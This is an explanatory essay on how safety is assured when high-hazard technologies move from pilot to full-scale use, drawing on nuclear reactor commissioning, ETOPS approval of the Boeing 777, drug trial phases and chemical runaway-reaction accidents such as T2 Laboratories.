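# Safety assurance from pilot to full-scale deployment of high-hazard technologies

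## What is a pilot, and what does it mean to assure safety?

Safety assurance means producing evidence that a system is acceptably safe and having someone judge that evidence. Engineers and regulators do this for chemical plants, nuclear reactors and aircraft, and more recently for automated vehicles and other AI systems. In most of these fields, a new technology goes through a pilot before it enters general use. A pilot is a real operation of the technology, limited in size, place, users or time, that its operator runs partly to learn. The full-scale operation that follows is routine use at commercial size or in commercial numbers, by ordinary staff and among the general public.

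A pilot is safe mostly because an accident would do little harm. The plant holds a small amount of material far from houses, and experts run it for only a short time. A full-scale plant lacks most of these protections. It holds much more material and is close to houses, so its safety has to come from accidents being very rare.

The US Code of Federal Regulations (*§ 91.305 Flight test areas*), for example, allows flight tests only over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. This means fewer people are below if the aircraft crashes, but apart from lowering the chance of a collision, it doesn't make a crash less likely. An airliner in service flies over cities every day, and the safety of its passengers and the people below depends on its not crashing.

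*A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000) describes how the American nuclear industry moved within a few years from limiting the damage from a severe accident to preventing one. Early power reactors were small. Remote sites were one traditional protection, and experts were confident that the containment building, the heavy structure around the reactor, would hold even if the core melted. In the later 1960s utilities ordered much larger plants and campaigned to build them closer to towns. A larger core produces more decay heat, the heat that radioactive material gives off after shutdown, but manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In October 1967 a task force of the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, acknowledged that a loss of cooling water could lead to a breach of containment if the emergency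 cooling failed. From then on, protecting the public depended on preventing a severe accident, and therefore on emergency cooling systems that engineers had very little experience with.

### Hazard, risk and exposure

A hypothetical company has a new process for making a solvent. Its chemists first run the reaction in a flask on the bench, then in a pilot plant, then in a factory. If the mixture overheats, it gives off a poisonous gas.

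The gas is the hazard: a source of possible harm, present in the flask as much as in the factory. Risk is the probability of the harm multiplied by its consequence. Exposure is the amount of operation in which the harm could occur, which for this process means the number of batches. (For other technologies it might be hours, miles, flights or conversations.) Put together, they give

expected deaths per year = batches per year × probability of a release per batch × deaths per release.

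Suppose a pilot plant makes 50 batches a year, one batch in 10,000 goes wrong, and a release would kill the two operators. The expected toll is 0.01 deaths a year, or one death a century. The company then builds a factory that makes 5,000 batches a year, with 200 people in reach of the gas. If each batch is as likely to go wrong as before, a release happens every two years on average and the expected toll is 100 deaths a year. Scale alone has made the toll ten thousand times higher, because there are 100 times as many batches and each release kills 100 times as many people. To match the pilot's toll, the factory would need a failure rate of one batch in 100 million. A year of 50 uneventful pilot batches is almost no evidence that the process is that reliable.

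Multiplying an accident's probability by its death toll gives the same result for one accident that kills 200 people as for 200 accidents that kill one person each. Many people would not regard those as equally bad, and a safety target can set the probability and the size of the accident separately. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) gives an illustration in which a risk becomes unacceptable at a yearly probability of one in ten million of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. For an event that kills exactly 1,000, this averages one death every 10,000 years, a small figure that doesn't show that all the deaths would happen on the same day.

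### The safety case and its limits

To show that its factory meets such a target, the company would, in many industries, write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts. The objectives define "safe enough", for instance as a ceiling on the yearly probability of a fatal release. The arguments explain why the factory meets the objectives, and the evidence (test results, calculations, inspection records) supports the arguments. The scope states the conditions under which the case holds. The developer usually writes the case, somebody independent reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. The system is assumed to be unsafe until the argument is convincing.

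A safety case is more demanding than a list of good practices, because a company can follow every design rule and still not have explained why the plant is safe. Partly for this reason, safety cases spread after accidents in the 1960s to 1980s. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the complaint that safety cases can give false assurance, because an adequate one is very hard to write and to review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that the method works, though most practitioners believe it does. The complaint has some force, particularly for new technologies, because a well-organised argument can rest on a pilot that was too small to support it. A reviewer who checks only that each claim has a document attached will not notice this.

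The scope of a safety case tends to get too little attention. A system's operating limits are the conditions for which someone has argued that it is safe; for automated vehicles, the usual term is the operational design domain. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) compare a humanoid robot that helps residents in a retirement home with a physically identical one that works in a factory. The hazards differ, and so do the measures against them. They also consider it unrealistic to assume that an autonomous system will always stay within its limits, so the safety case has to cover what happens when it doesn't.

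For the solvent, the pilot's operating limits might be batches of up to 50 kilograms, with two chemists in the room and nobody living within a kilometre. The factory falls outside all of these limits. The assurance gap is the difference between what the pilot's evidence shows and what must be shown for full-scale operation. The company can close some of this gap with further tests and calculation, but it must first find where the gap lies.

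### Four ways in which evidence fails to carry over

The first is that the physics or the design changes. During the late 1960s, Walker writes, reactor designs went from 500 to 800 to 1,000 megawatts while operating experience was still limited to units of about 200 megawatts or less. The industry called this "design by extrapolation" and had already used it for coal-fired stations, at first with good results. The emergency cooling of the large reactors was based on calculations. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested emergency cooling on a model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. They heated the core electrically, let the cooling water escape and injected emergency water. Steam pressure blocked this water, and about 90 per cent of it flowed out through the same break as the original cooling water. The result was alarming because nobody had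 predicted it, which cast doubt on the methods engineers were using to predict how a real reactor would behave. It did not prove that a real system would fail, because the model differed from a real reactor in so many respects.

Exposure also multiplies, as in the solvent arithmetic, and some harms appear only after large quantities have been used or a long time has passed. The insecticide DDT built up in body fat, soil and groundwater, and resistant strains of insects developed as its use continued. An accurate record of a one-season trial in one field, with no injuries, would have shown almost none of these effects.

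A pilot can also differ from full-scale deployment in its people and setting. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes*, which carried an automated air-defence system called Aegis, shot down an Iranian airliner in the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's data tapes showed that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew in the combat information centre had reported that it was descending. Investigators concluded that the equipment had worked properly and blamed human error. In *Society as a laboratory*, the sociologists Krohn and Weyer (1994) respond that a badly designed link between crew and machine is also a human error, made by designers who lacked reliable data on how people and equipment behave together under realistic conditions. They add that the design had not allowed for combat in such a confined area. Whoever was at fault, a test of the equipment alone could not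 show how a frightened crew would use it in a crowded gulf. The solvent company will face a milder version of this problem when shift workers take over from the chemists who invented the process.

Finally, the rules or the checks can change. The space shuttle's first flights had ejector seats, which later flights lacked. According to Krohn and Weyer, those early flights were then used to justify lower reliability standards, so a record built with the seats became an argument for flying without them. Checks can also weaken without anyone deciding to weaken them. By Walker's figures, the Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff grew by about 50 per cent between 1965 and 1970, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 per cent. That left roughly a fifth as many staff for each case, just as the plants were becoming larger and less familiar.

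### What novelty adds

All four problems can arise when an old technology moves to a new place. A novel technology also has no settled design standard and no record of past failures from which to estimate how often things go wrong.

Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if operational experience with it is so limited that nobody can straightforwardly assess its benefits and risks from that experience. He does not count a new bridge of a known design. The textbook chapter *Experimental Technology & The Principles of Engineering Ethics* treats this as a matter of degree and allows that even a new bridge may be experimental to some extent, which seems the safer way to put it. People can also have more experience with some parts of a technology than with others. Van de Poel points out that more than fifty years of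 nuclear power is long experience of running reactors, but very short for storing waste that must stay isolated for up to 10,000 years.

The Atomic Energy Commission had no universal safety standards when it began licensing reactors. Walker explains that the technology was too new for them, so the commission judged each reactor separately. In 1956 the chairman of its advisory committee on reactor safety told Congress that whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment". Krohn and Weyer cite a 1965 internal memorandum in which Clifford Beck, a senior commission official, argued that even in principle there was no objective method for calculating the probability of improbable accidents. Any such calculation depends on someone's judgment about which conditions to include.

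### Technology as a social experiment

If some uncertainty always remains after testing, the first years of general use are also a kind of test, and the public is exposed to it. Krohn and Weyer base this argument on the special position of the laboratory. Society allows scientists to be wrong there because their operations can be interrupted or reversed, or have effects too small to matter. This no longer holds once the trial moves into a working power station or a farmer's field, where everyone nearby bears the risk of scientific error. Safety researchers face a further difficulty because they need to observe accidents to confirm or refute theories that are meant to prevent them.

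Kroes, in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems: The Problem of Control*, argues that introducing a technology into society is not an experiment in the sense used in the natural and social sciences. The comparison is certainly weakest on control, since Krohn and Weyer themselves accept that researchers who leave the laboratory lose some or all of their control over the conditions. But they call a change an experiment only if it has hypotheses about what will happen, arrangements for observing the effects and an organised research process. If there is no organised research process, they prefer the term "hazardous evolutionary changes". These requirements are a useful test whether or not one uses the word "experiment". A company that sells its solvent across a continent and keeps no health records fails the test, because it exposes a great many people without arranging to observe the effects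 on them.

Van de Poel thinks informed consent, which medicine uses to make experiments acceptable, transfers badly to experiments of this kind. The neighbours of a chemical plant share one collective risk, so requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto. With a truly new technology, the information they would need to consent may not exist. He proposes sixteen conditions instead. Seven concern the prevention of harm: the experimenters should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, then monitor those risks, stay able to stop the experiment, contain the hazards, scale up deliberately, avoid locking society into the technology, and preserve society's resilience. The other nine require a reasonable expectation of benefit, a clear division of responsibilities, approval by democratically legitimate bodies, the ability of those affected to influence the experiment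 and withdraw from it, and fair treatment, including compensation for irreversible harm. Each condition is binding unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects the conditions to be revised with experience.

The hardest objection to answer when demanding proof of safety before release is that some hazards appear only in use. Krohn and Weyer consider it an illusion that laboratory and field tests could cover every relevant factor broadly enough and for long enough. The case of DDT supports their view, and at first sight so does the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, which began with a candle that someone was using to look for leaks. A major 1974 study of reactor accidents had not included burning cable insulation among the ways a serious accident could start.

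However, engineers could have learned much of what they learned after Browns Ferry without a fire, if someone had thought of the hazard. Once they took the danger of a candle flame seriously, they ran simulation tests that assumed one and found unexpected deficiencies in almost all American reactors. Hazards discovered "only in use" therefore include both those that no affordable test could have revealed and those that nobody had thought to test for, and a developer is excused only for the first kind. This makes van de Poel's first condition, to exhaust the other ways of learning, more demanding than it seems.

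Companies do not automatically learn from using a technology, either. After outbreaks of a severe skin disease among chemical workers in 1949, a scientist working with the German firm Boehringer traced the cause to dioxin, an unwanted by-product of certain herbicides. Boehringer changed its process, and in 1957 it told the other manufacturers worldwide about the danger and the remedy. Krohn and Weyer report that Dow filed the letter and forgot it, and that production by the uncorrected method increased as demand for the herbicides rose.

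## How do established industries move from trial to full operation?

Some industries make this learning mandatory by placing hold points between the trial and routine use. At each hold point, work must stop until a named authority has accepted the evidence. Nuclear power stations, chemical plants, new medicines and long-range airliners all go through such stages, though the authority is not always from outside the company.

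### Nuclear power stations

The operator of a new reactor spends many months commissioning it, which means testing it in stages between construction and full power. *SSG-28 Commissioning for Nuclear Power Plants*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the usual order. The first tests take place with no fuel in the reactor. Engineers check pumps, valves and circuits one at a time, then run whole systems, first cold and then at working temperature and pressure. An accident at this stage could injure a worker, but without fuel the core has no radioactive material to release.

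According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Initial Test Programs for Water-Cooled Nuclear Power Plants* (2013), operators have typically allowed at least nine months for tests before loading fuel and three months for the tests that follow. An operator that wants a much shorter schedule should justify it.

The IAEA advises against authorising fuel loading at a nuclear plant unless both the operator and the regulator find the earlier test results acceptable. The regulator should also have reviewed the staffing, training, operating limits and emergency procedures. Reviewers with no legal power to stop the work also visit. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) typically schedules its review one to two months before the first fuel is loaded, according to its *Industry Guideline Pre Operational Safety Reviews* (2025). During loading, the crew counts neutrons and compares the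 count with predictions. If the two diverge, loading stops until someone has explained why.

The next stage is first criticality, the point at which the chain reaction sustains itself. Operators first confirm that the automatic shutdown system works, then approach criticality in smaller and smaller steps. If the reactor responds unexpectedly, they shut it down immediately and do not resume until they understand why. Once the reactor is critical, they test it at the lowest power that gives steady readings, and may raise power only if the core's measured behaviour agrees with the values in the safety analysis.

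After that, power rises in steps, typically 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 per cent. For pressurised-water reactors, the NRC wants hold points at about 25, 50 and 75 per cent as a minimum. It points out that faults are easier to repair while the reactor has produced little power and so has built up few radioactive fission products. The people who approve each increase, however, can be the operator's own staff. The IAEA leaves it to each country whether the regulator must agree at every step, although it expects a regulatory review before routine operation at full power. (The US reactor pilot programme puts the Department of Energy in the NRC's place.)

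Both bodies hold that a plant's safety should never depend entirely on untested equipment, but no operator can follow that rule completely. The NRC notes that some equipment, such as the valves that close off the main steam lines, can be fully tested only after fuel loading. The IAEA also rules out any test that might damage the plant, so operators don't test the emergency cooling by breaking a main coolant pipe at full power. Commissioning is good at showing that a plant matches its design, but confidence that the design can handle the worst accidents still rests on calculations and on models like the one that surprised the researchers in Idaho.

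### Chemical plants

Chemical companies reassess the hazards each time they scale up a process. In the solvent company's laboratory, chemists would measure how much heat the reaction gives off and the temperature at which the mixture begins to decompose. The tests need only a few grams of material, and the company's own safety staff normally decide whether the results justify a pilot plant.

Once the pilot plant has been drawn up, a team works through the drawings in a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method that the British firm ICI developed in the 1960s. The team takes each pipe and vessel in turn and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "reverse". For the cooling water, "no" means that the flow has stopped, and the team works out what would happen to the batch, how the operators would notice and how long they would have to act. The company repeats the study on the drawings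 of the full-scale plant. A large vessel loses heat more slowly for its size than a small one, so a response that was right for the pilot plant, such as stopping the feed and waiting, may be wrong for the larger one.

The last check comes when the plant is finished. In the United States, a 1992 Occupational Safety and Health Administration rule requires a pre-startup safety review before highly hazardous chemicals enter a new plant. The employer must confirm that the plant matches its design, that operating and emergency procedures are ready, that the operators are trained, and that the hazard study's recommendations have been dealt with. The employer does this review itself and no government inspector has to sign it, so the manager who wants production to begin may be the person who declares the plant ready. European Union law is stricter about sites that hold large quantities of dangerous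 substances. The company running such a site must send a safety report to a public authority, which must forbid operation if the precautions are seriously deficient.

### New medicines

Drug regulators control exposure by limiting how many people take the drug. In the United States, a developer that has finished its laboratory and animal studies must wait 30 days before the first human trial, while the Food and Drug Administration decides whether to forbid the trial. An ethics committee must also approve it.

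Phase 1 of a drug's clinical trials usually involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, and mainly establishes which doses people tolerate. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take the drug so that researchers can see whether it seems to work and what the common side effects are. Phase 3 usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. The regulator then decides whether the company may sell the drug. Phase 4 studies take place after approval, while doctors are prescribing it.

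The regulator or the sponsor can halt a trial in any phase. The sponsor often does so on the advice of an independent committee that sees the results as they come in. Each participant can also leave, which the neighbours of a chemical plant cannot easily do.

Phase 4 is necessary because earlier trials test a drug on a limited range and number of patients. They often exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses, and a side effect that affects one person in 20,000 will probably not appear among 3,000 patients. In 2004, five years after approval, Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx because a trial had shown a higher risk of heart attack and stroke. The withdrawal protected future patients, but the drug had already harmed others.

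### Twin-engine airliners far from an airport

When a twin-engine airliner loses one engine over the ocean, it has to reach an airport on the remaining one. For decades American rules kept these aircraft within 60 minutes of an airport, measured at their one-engine speed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) first made exceptions in 1977, allowing 75 minutes in the Caribbean. It allowed 120 minutes in 1985, when airlines wanted better routes to Europe, and 180 minutes in 1988. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) recounts this history and turns the earlier guidance on these longer flights, which the industry calls ETOPS, into binding rules.

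Permission depends on the in-flight shutdown rate, which is the number of engine shutdowns in flight over the past twelve months divided by the hours the engines have run, across all aircraft worldwide with the same combination of airframe and engine. The rates below are from the text of the FAA's design standard, *Extended Operations (ETOPS)*. The last column gives what the FAA normally asked of each airline under the guidance before 2007.

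| Flying time from an airport | Highest shutdown rate | Airline's own experience |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours (one in 20,000 hours) | 12 months with that aircraft and engine |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 per 1,000 engine-hours (one in 50,000 hours) | 12 months of 120-minute operation |
| Over 180 minutes | 0.01 per 1,000 engine-hours (one in 100,000 hours) | For 207 minutes, a current 180-minute approval |

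On this route, the world fleet must normally run for at least 250,000 engine-hours before the FAA assesses it. An engine would be expected to have about five shutdowns in that time at the rate for 180 minutes, and twelve or thirteen at the rate for 120 minutes, so the record is long enough to give a fair idea of which standard the engine meets. A hundred aircraft flying ten hours a day would build up such a record in about four months, while ten aircraft would need more than three years.

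The manufacturer and the airline need separate approvals, and the FAA can refuse either. It can also later withdraw the aircraft's approval or cut an airline's permitted distance. It does not revoke an airline's approval because of a high shutdown rate alone. In the FAA's example, one shutdown in a year puts a fleet of ten aircraft at 0.014, above the strictest limit, while a fleet of a hundred could have seven and stay below it. The FAA therefore looks for a common cause before it acts, which is sensible but leaves the final decision to judgment.

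The shutdown rate also doesn't account for a single cause stopping both engines, such as a loss of fuel. On an eight-hour flight at the 180-minute rate, an engine would shut down about once in 3,000 flights, and the other would then fail within three hours in about one in 17,000 of those cases. Together, these rates give roughly one double failure in 50 million flights, but only if the two failures are independent. In 2001 a twin-engine airliner lost both engines over the eastern Atlantic because fuel had leaked away without the crew realising it, and it had to land without power. The 2007 rules added a requirement for a low-fuel warning.

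The FAA says the programme also made engines more reliable. The agency once considered a shutdown rate of 0.02 the best the industry could achieve, but by 2007 rates had fallen to 0.01 or lower. It credits the design changes and maintenance that manufacturers and airlines undertook to stay under the limit. Engines might have improved anyway, but the limit gave companies a strong reason to investigate every shutdown.

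### The Boeing 777

Boeing wanted its new twin-engine 777 to be allowed to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport from its first day in service. According to HeraldNet's *20 years after 777's first commercial flight, Boeing crafts a successor*, this permission gave the 777 an advantage over the four-engine Airbus A340 and the three-engine MD-11. A new aircraft has no service record, so the FAA created a second route to approval, "early ETOPS", based on other evidence.

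Boeing had to show that the 777 was free of the design flaws that had caused trouble on earlier aircraft. The company defended its plan in The Seattle Times' *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (1993), promising more than 70 new tests for the engines and more than 140 for the other systems. Key.Aero reports that the flight tests included eight 180-minute single-engine flights. A validation programme also ran for 1,000 cycles, each one flight from start-up to shutdown. According to a Boeing announcement that a forum user reposted under *How Boeing lost their way*, United Airlines staff took part in 90 of these cycles, totalling about 400 hours. A system for reporting and correcting problems was to continue into early service.

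According to Air Data News' *First Boeing 777 delivered in the world completes 30 years*, the FAA gave its approval on 30 May 1995 and the aircraft entered service on 7 June. The journalist Guy Norris reported at the time, however, that European regulators would allow no more than 120 minutes at first, and wanted 50,000 engine-hours of acceptable service before allowing 180 minutes for the version with General Electric engines.

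The Europeans had a point, because the tests were too short to measure the shutdown rate. If all 1,000 cycles had been as long as the 90 with United, they would have amounted to about 8,900 engine-hours. In that time, an engine that just met the 180-minute limit on shutdowns would average 0.2 shutdowns, and one that just met the looser 120-minute limit would average 0.4. Either would most likely have finished the tests without a shutdown. Boeing argued instead that engineers knew why earlier engines had shut down, had removed those causes, and had looked hard for new ones.

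The 777 went on to do well in service, and Boeing (2007) announced that it had completed a million ETOPS flights. That figure is the manufacturer's own, and the 777 might well have passed the ordinary route too, so its record doesn't show whether the shorter route would stop a bad aircraft. A little evidence suggests that the shorter route could at least delay one that wasn't ready. The version with General Electric engines was due to receive approval in December 1995, but FlightGlobal reported that its 1,000-cycle test began only at the end of March 1996.

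The 777 case supports shortening a stage when engineers have a long list of past failures on similar machines and test specifically for them, and when someone keeps monitoring afterwards. It is much weaker support for shortening a stage with a technology that has no predecessors, because its developer has no such list. The FAA has since added a compromise, in which 15,000 engine-hours of service replace part of the early ETOPS flight testing.

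### The parts of a sound gate

A gate, meaning an effective hold point, has five parts: a stated claim, evidence for it, a limit on the exposure that follows, an independent authority, and a way to return to the previous stage.

Suppose the solvent company wants to go from 50-kilogram batches to 500. It needs a claim that a test could refute, which "the pilot went well" is too vague to be. It could claim that if the stirrer stops, the cooling system will keep a 500-kilogram batch below its decomposition temperature. To test this, the company can fill the vessel with a harmless liquid, heat it as the reaction would, stop the stirrer and measure the temperature. It should write down the acceptable result beforehand. If the test succeeds, the company might approve only 20 batches at 500 kilograms, with the area around the plant empty. Someone whose pay does not depend on the start date should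 make that decision, and the company should keep the small vessel in working order in case it has to return to smaller batches.

The limit on exposure is probably the easiest part to copy. A staged release of an AI system limits exposure by definition, but unless it also tests a claim that the evidence could refute, it only slows the launch. Independence is harder to achieve, as the American pre-startup review and the reactor power steps show. The way back also changes between stages. Before first criticality, a crew can remove fresh fuel from a reactor fairly easily, but after months at power the fuel is intensely radioactive and needs cooling even when the reactor is off. ETOPS has an unusually good way back, since an airline that loses its permission can keep flying the same aircraft on routes closer to land.

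### Technology readiness levels

Engineers and funding agencies often describe progress by technology readiness level, a scale NASA began developing in the 1970s. At level 1, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 6, they have demonstrated a prototype in a relevant environment, and at level 9, the complete system has worked in actual operation.

The scale measures whether a technology works, so a high level is not evidence that it is safe. The solvent factory reaches level 9 when it reliably makes solvent, even if one batch in 10,000 releases poisonous gas. DDT was a mature product by any such measure while it was building up in soil and body fat. A level 9 technology has operating records that a safety reviewer can examine, but a few successful operations can be enough to reach that level, so the records may be no longer than those from a pilot project.

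### Schedules and money already spent

Critics often say that hold points come too late for anyone to say no. By the time a power station is ready for fuel, its owner has spent most of the construction budget and is paying interest on it every day. The money is gone whatever the decision, so it should not affect the judgment of whether the plant is safe, but people find it hard to abandon something they have paid for.

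Commissioning procedures leave room for schedule pressure. The IAEA allows operators to carry unresolved issues into the next commissioning stage if they accept that the issues must be cleared before or during that stage. It also allows acceptance criteria to be changed, after a review, if the plant cannot meet them. Either step may be right in a particular case, since a criterion can be badly chosen, but the manager of a late project would also have reason to ask for both.

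The 777's timetable shows how little time a regulator may have to decide. Norris reported that FAA officials were still assessing the last evidence when Boeing formally handed the first aircraft to United. Ron Woodard, the head of Boeing's airliner business, said the company had done everything necessary and "now it's up to them". The FAA gave its approval eight days before the first passenger flight, which Boeing describes as a transatlantic ETOPS flight. This doesn't show that the FAA lowered its standard, but a refusal would have been very public.

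Regulators can more easily withhold full approval when doing so causes less disruption. European regulators could restrict the 777 to routes within 120 minutes of a diversion airport without grounding it. Air & Space Magazine's *Moments-Milestones Old Faithful* reports that the restriction lasted one year. Regulators have few comparable options once a power station is built, which is a good reason to settle as much as possible before construction. For advanced reactors, the NRC's stated goal is to resolve all safety issues before it authorises construction, although it accepts that some tests of new designs may have to wait until after fuel loading and startup.

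## Which hazards grow when a plant is scaled up?

To settle safety questions before construction, engineers need to know which hazards will be worse in the full-scale plant than in the pilot. In chemical plants, the best understood of these is heat. Many industrial reactions give off heat, and if it builds up, the reaction speeds up and produces even more. This is called a runaway reaction, and it can burst the vessel.

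### Heat and the size of the vessel

A reaction produces heat throughout the liquid, but in a simple vessel the heat leaves only through the wall. Doubling every dimension of the vessel increases its volume eightfold and its wall area fourfold, so each litre has half as much wall to cool it. For vessels of the same shape, the wall area per litre is inversely proportional to the cube root of the volume.

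T2 Laboratories, a small company in Jacksonville, Florida, developed a petrol additive in a one-litre reactor and then produced it in a 2,450-gallon one, which held about 9,270 litres. The cube root of 9,270 is about 21, so each litre had about one twenty-first as much wall area. If both vessels had been cubes, the wall area per litre would have fallen from 600 square centimetres to 29.

The rule is only a guide to how much cooling a plant will have. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, notes in *Toxic Chemical Vapor Cloud Release* (2006) that the rule assumes similar proportions, similar stirring and a cooling jacket over the same share of the wall at both scales. Engineers can also add cooling coils, or let solvent boil off and condense it, but the process then depends on more equipment that can fail.

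The Soviet chemist Nikolai Semenov worked out in the 1920s when cooling through the wall stops being enough. His balance compares two quantities:

heat produced per second = V × q × e^(−E/RT)

heat removed per second = U × S × (T − Tc)

V is the volume of liquid, S the area of cooled wall, T the temperature of the liquid and Tc that of the coolant, both in kelvin. U measures how readily heat passes through the wall. R is the gas constant, and q and E (the activation energy) are constants of the reaction. As the liquid gets hotter, the heat removed rises linearly, while the heat produced rises exponentially. A reaction with an activation energy of 100 kilojoules per mole runs about 80 per cent faster at 460 K (187 °C) than at 450 K (177 °C).

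If the coolant is cold enough, the two quantities are equal at two temperatures. The batch is stable at the lower one, because a slight rise in temperature increases the cooling more than the heating. Above the higher one, the heating wins and the reaction runs away. With warmer coolant or less wall per litre, the two temperatures move closer together until they meet. There, the heat produced equals the heat removed, and both rise equally fast with temperature:

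V × q × e^(−E/RT) = U × S × (T − Tc)

V × q × e^(−E/RT) × E/RT² = U × S

Dividing the first equation by the second gives the critical temperature difference:

T − Tc = RT²/E

For the reaction above, this is 8.314 × 450² ÷ 100,000, or about 17 degrees. If a batch can shed its heat only when it is more than 17 degrees hotter than its coolant, it has no stable temperature. The calculation is conservative because it ignores how a real reaction slows as its ingredients are used up.

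A batch in a larger vessel reaches the limit at a lower temperature, even though vessel size does not appear in this formula. If a one-litre laboratory vessel reaches the limit at 450 K, a factory vessel with 1/21 as much wall area per litre reaches it at about 401 K. A reaction that holds steady at 420 K in the laboratory vessel would not do so in the larger one, however cold the coolant, unless something besides the wall removed heat.

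A small-scale test can fail to reveal that a reaction could run away. In a one-litre flask, heat escapes about as fast as the reaction produces it, and the chemist may even have to add heat to keep the reaction going. The mixture stays close to its intended temperature, so nobody finds out how it behaves when it is much hotter. In a large vessel without enough cooling, most of the heat stays in the liquid, which can become hot enough for the solvent or the product to react as well, and by then the reaction is often too fast to stop.

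### T2 Laboratories

T2 began as a solvent-blending business owned by a chemist and a chemical engineer. In 1998 a distributor asked them to make MCMT, an additive that raises the octane rating of petrol. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), neither owner had worked with reactive processes before, and they hesitated for two years. The chemist worked from old patents, which describe how to make a substance but generally not what can go wrong. In 2000 and 2001 he ran about 110 test batches in the one-litre reactor to establish the chemistry and find the best yield. He sometimes had to heat the reactor but never had to cool it. He reported no extreme heating and no temperature above 193 °C.

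T2's 110 test batches together would have filled little more than 1 per cent of its next reactor, the second-hand 2,450-gallon vessel. The first full-scale batch, in January 2004, gave off unexpected heat in its first step, in which molten sodium reacts with another ingredient. T2 added cooling to that step and continued production. The reaction ran away in Batch 5, and Batch 10 also became hotter than expected. The company changed the recipe in each of the first ten batches, so it could not isolate the cause. After Batch 11, the chemical engineer told investors that the plant had started up successfully.

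T2's first ten batches were in effect its pilot, though the company ran them in the full-size reactor with other businesses nearby. Three of the ten produced unexpected heat, which was a clear warning. A hold point would have required someone to explain the heat before regular production began.

T2 increased its batch size by one-third in July 2005, starting with Batch 42. The Board found no record of any new analysis, although a larger batch could release more energy and probably needed different cooling and pressure relief. By December 2007, the company was making three batches a week.

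City water cooled the reactor by flowing into a jacket around the vessel and boiling away. One stuck valve, blocked pipe or faulty temperature reading could disable the cooling, and the operators had no backup supply immediately available. Employees told investigators that T2 ran the cooling system's parts until they broke. The process needed cooling only after it was scaled up, so the chemist's laboratory tests could not show what would happen if the cooling failed.

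On 19 December 2007, during Batch 175, an operator reported a cooling problem at 1.23 pm. Ten minutes later the reactor burst and its contents exploded with the force of about 1,400 pounds of TNT. The explosion killed four people, including the owner who was a chemical engineer, and injured 32, 28 of whom worked at neighbouring businesses. The Board had the operator's report and had ruled out the other causes, so it concluded that the cooling was insufficient, but it never established which part of the cooling system had failed.

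Its laboratory tests explain why the explosion was so violent. Above about 199 °C, the sodium also reacted with the solvent, releasing far more energy than the intended reaction. The chemist's hottest test had stopped about 6 degrees below that temperature, and the plant normally ran only 22 degrees below it.

### Larger vessels and larger batches

MFG Chemical, in Dalton, Georgia, made three trial batches of triallyl cyanurate, a chemical used in rubber, in a 30-gallon reactor before its first production batch. In the first two trials, staff added one of the main ingredients gradually. In the third, they added all the main ingredients at once and kept the mixture below 10 °C, which was easy in such a small vessel. For the production batch, in April 2004, they again added everything at once, but the reactor held 4,000 gallons and had about one-fifth as much wall area per gallon for cooling.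 The procedure set no temperature limit.

The reaction ran away and released toxic vapour for about eight hours. More than 200 families had to leave their homes, and 154 people needed treatment. MFG had planned its cooling around a later step, neutralising an acid, and had not expected the main reaction to give off much heat. Adding the ingredients all at once probably did as much harm as the size of the vessel, because operators who add an ingredient gradually can stop adding it if the temperature rises.

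In 1996 Morton International enlarged a process already in production at its dye plant in Paterson, New Jersey, moving from 1,000-gallon to 2,000-gallon reactors and making each batch about 9 per cent larger. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chemical Manufacturing Incident*, this left about 10 per cent less cooling area per gallon. The temperature had overrun in five of the 25 batches before the change, and it did so in three of the six after it. In the next batch, in April 1998, the reaction ran away, blew the hatch off the reactor and injured nine people.

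The evidence that overruns became more frequent comes from only a few batches. If the enlargement had made no difference, at least three of the eight overruns would still fall among the last six batches by chance about one time in six. With the illustrative figures used earlier, a 10 per cent loss of cooling area lowers the temperature at which the batch becomes unstable by only about 2 degrees. If this loss mattered, it was because Morton was already running the process close to its limit. The earlier overruns were evidence of this, but supervisors saw high temperatures as a threat to the quality of the dye. Managers did not investigate even after operators wrote "cooling water of no use" on a batch sheet in 1997.

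In January 2006 a customer of Synthron, in Morganton, North Carolina, ordered 12 per cent more of an additive than a standard batch would yield, and the superintendent decided to make it all in one batch in the usual reactor. The recipe called for adding some of the monomer, the reactive ingredient, at the start and the rest gradually. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Runaway Chemical Reaction and Vapor Cloud Explosion* (2007), he added nearly all of the extra monomer at the start, which raised the initial amount by 45 per cent. Synthron was also short of one solvent and partly replaced it with another that boiled at a higher temperature. Together, these changes raised the peak heat output to at least 2.3 times its normal level, more than the condenser could remove. Solvent vapour escaped and exploded, killing one worker and injuring 14 people.

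### What a test would have shown

A calorimetry test could have revealed the danger in each of these cases before production. The test uses a small vessel that loses very little heat, so a few grams of the mixture behave much as they would in a large tank. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board tested T2's recipe with about 50 grams of material in a 116-millilitre cell. During the second reaction, the temperature rose by as much as 1,300 °C a minute, and the cell burst.

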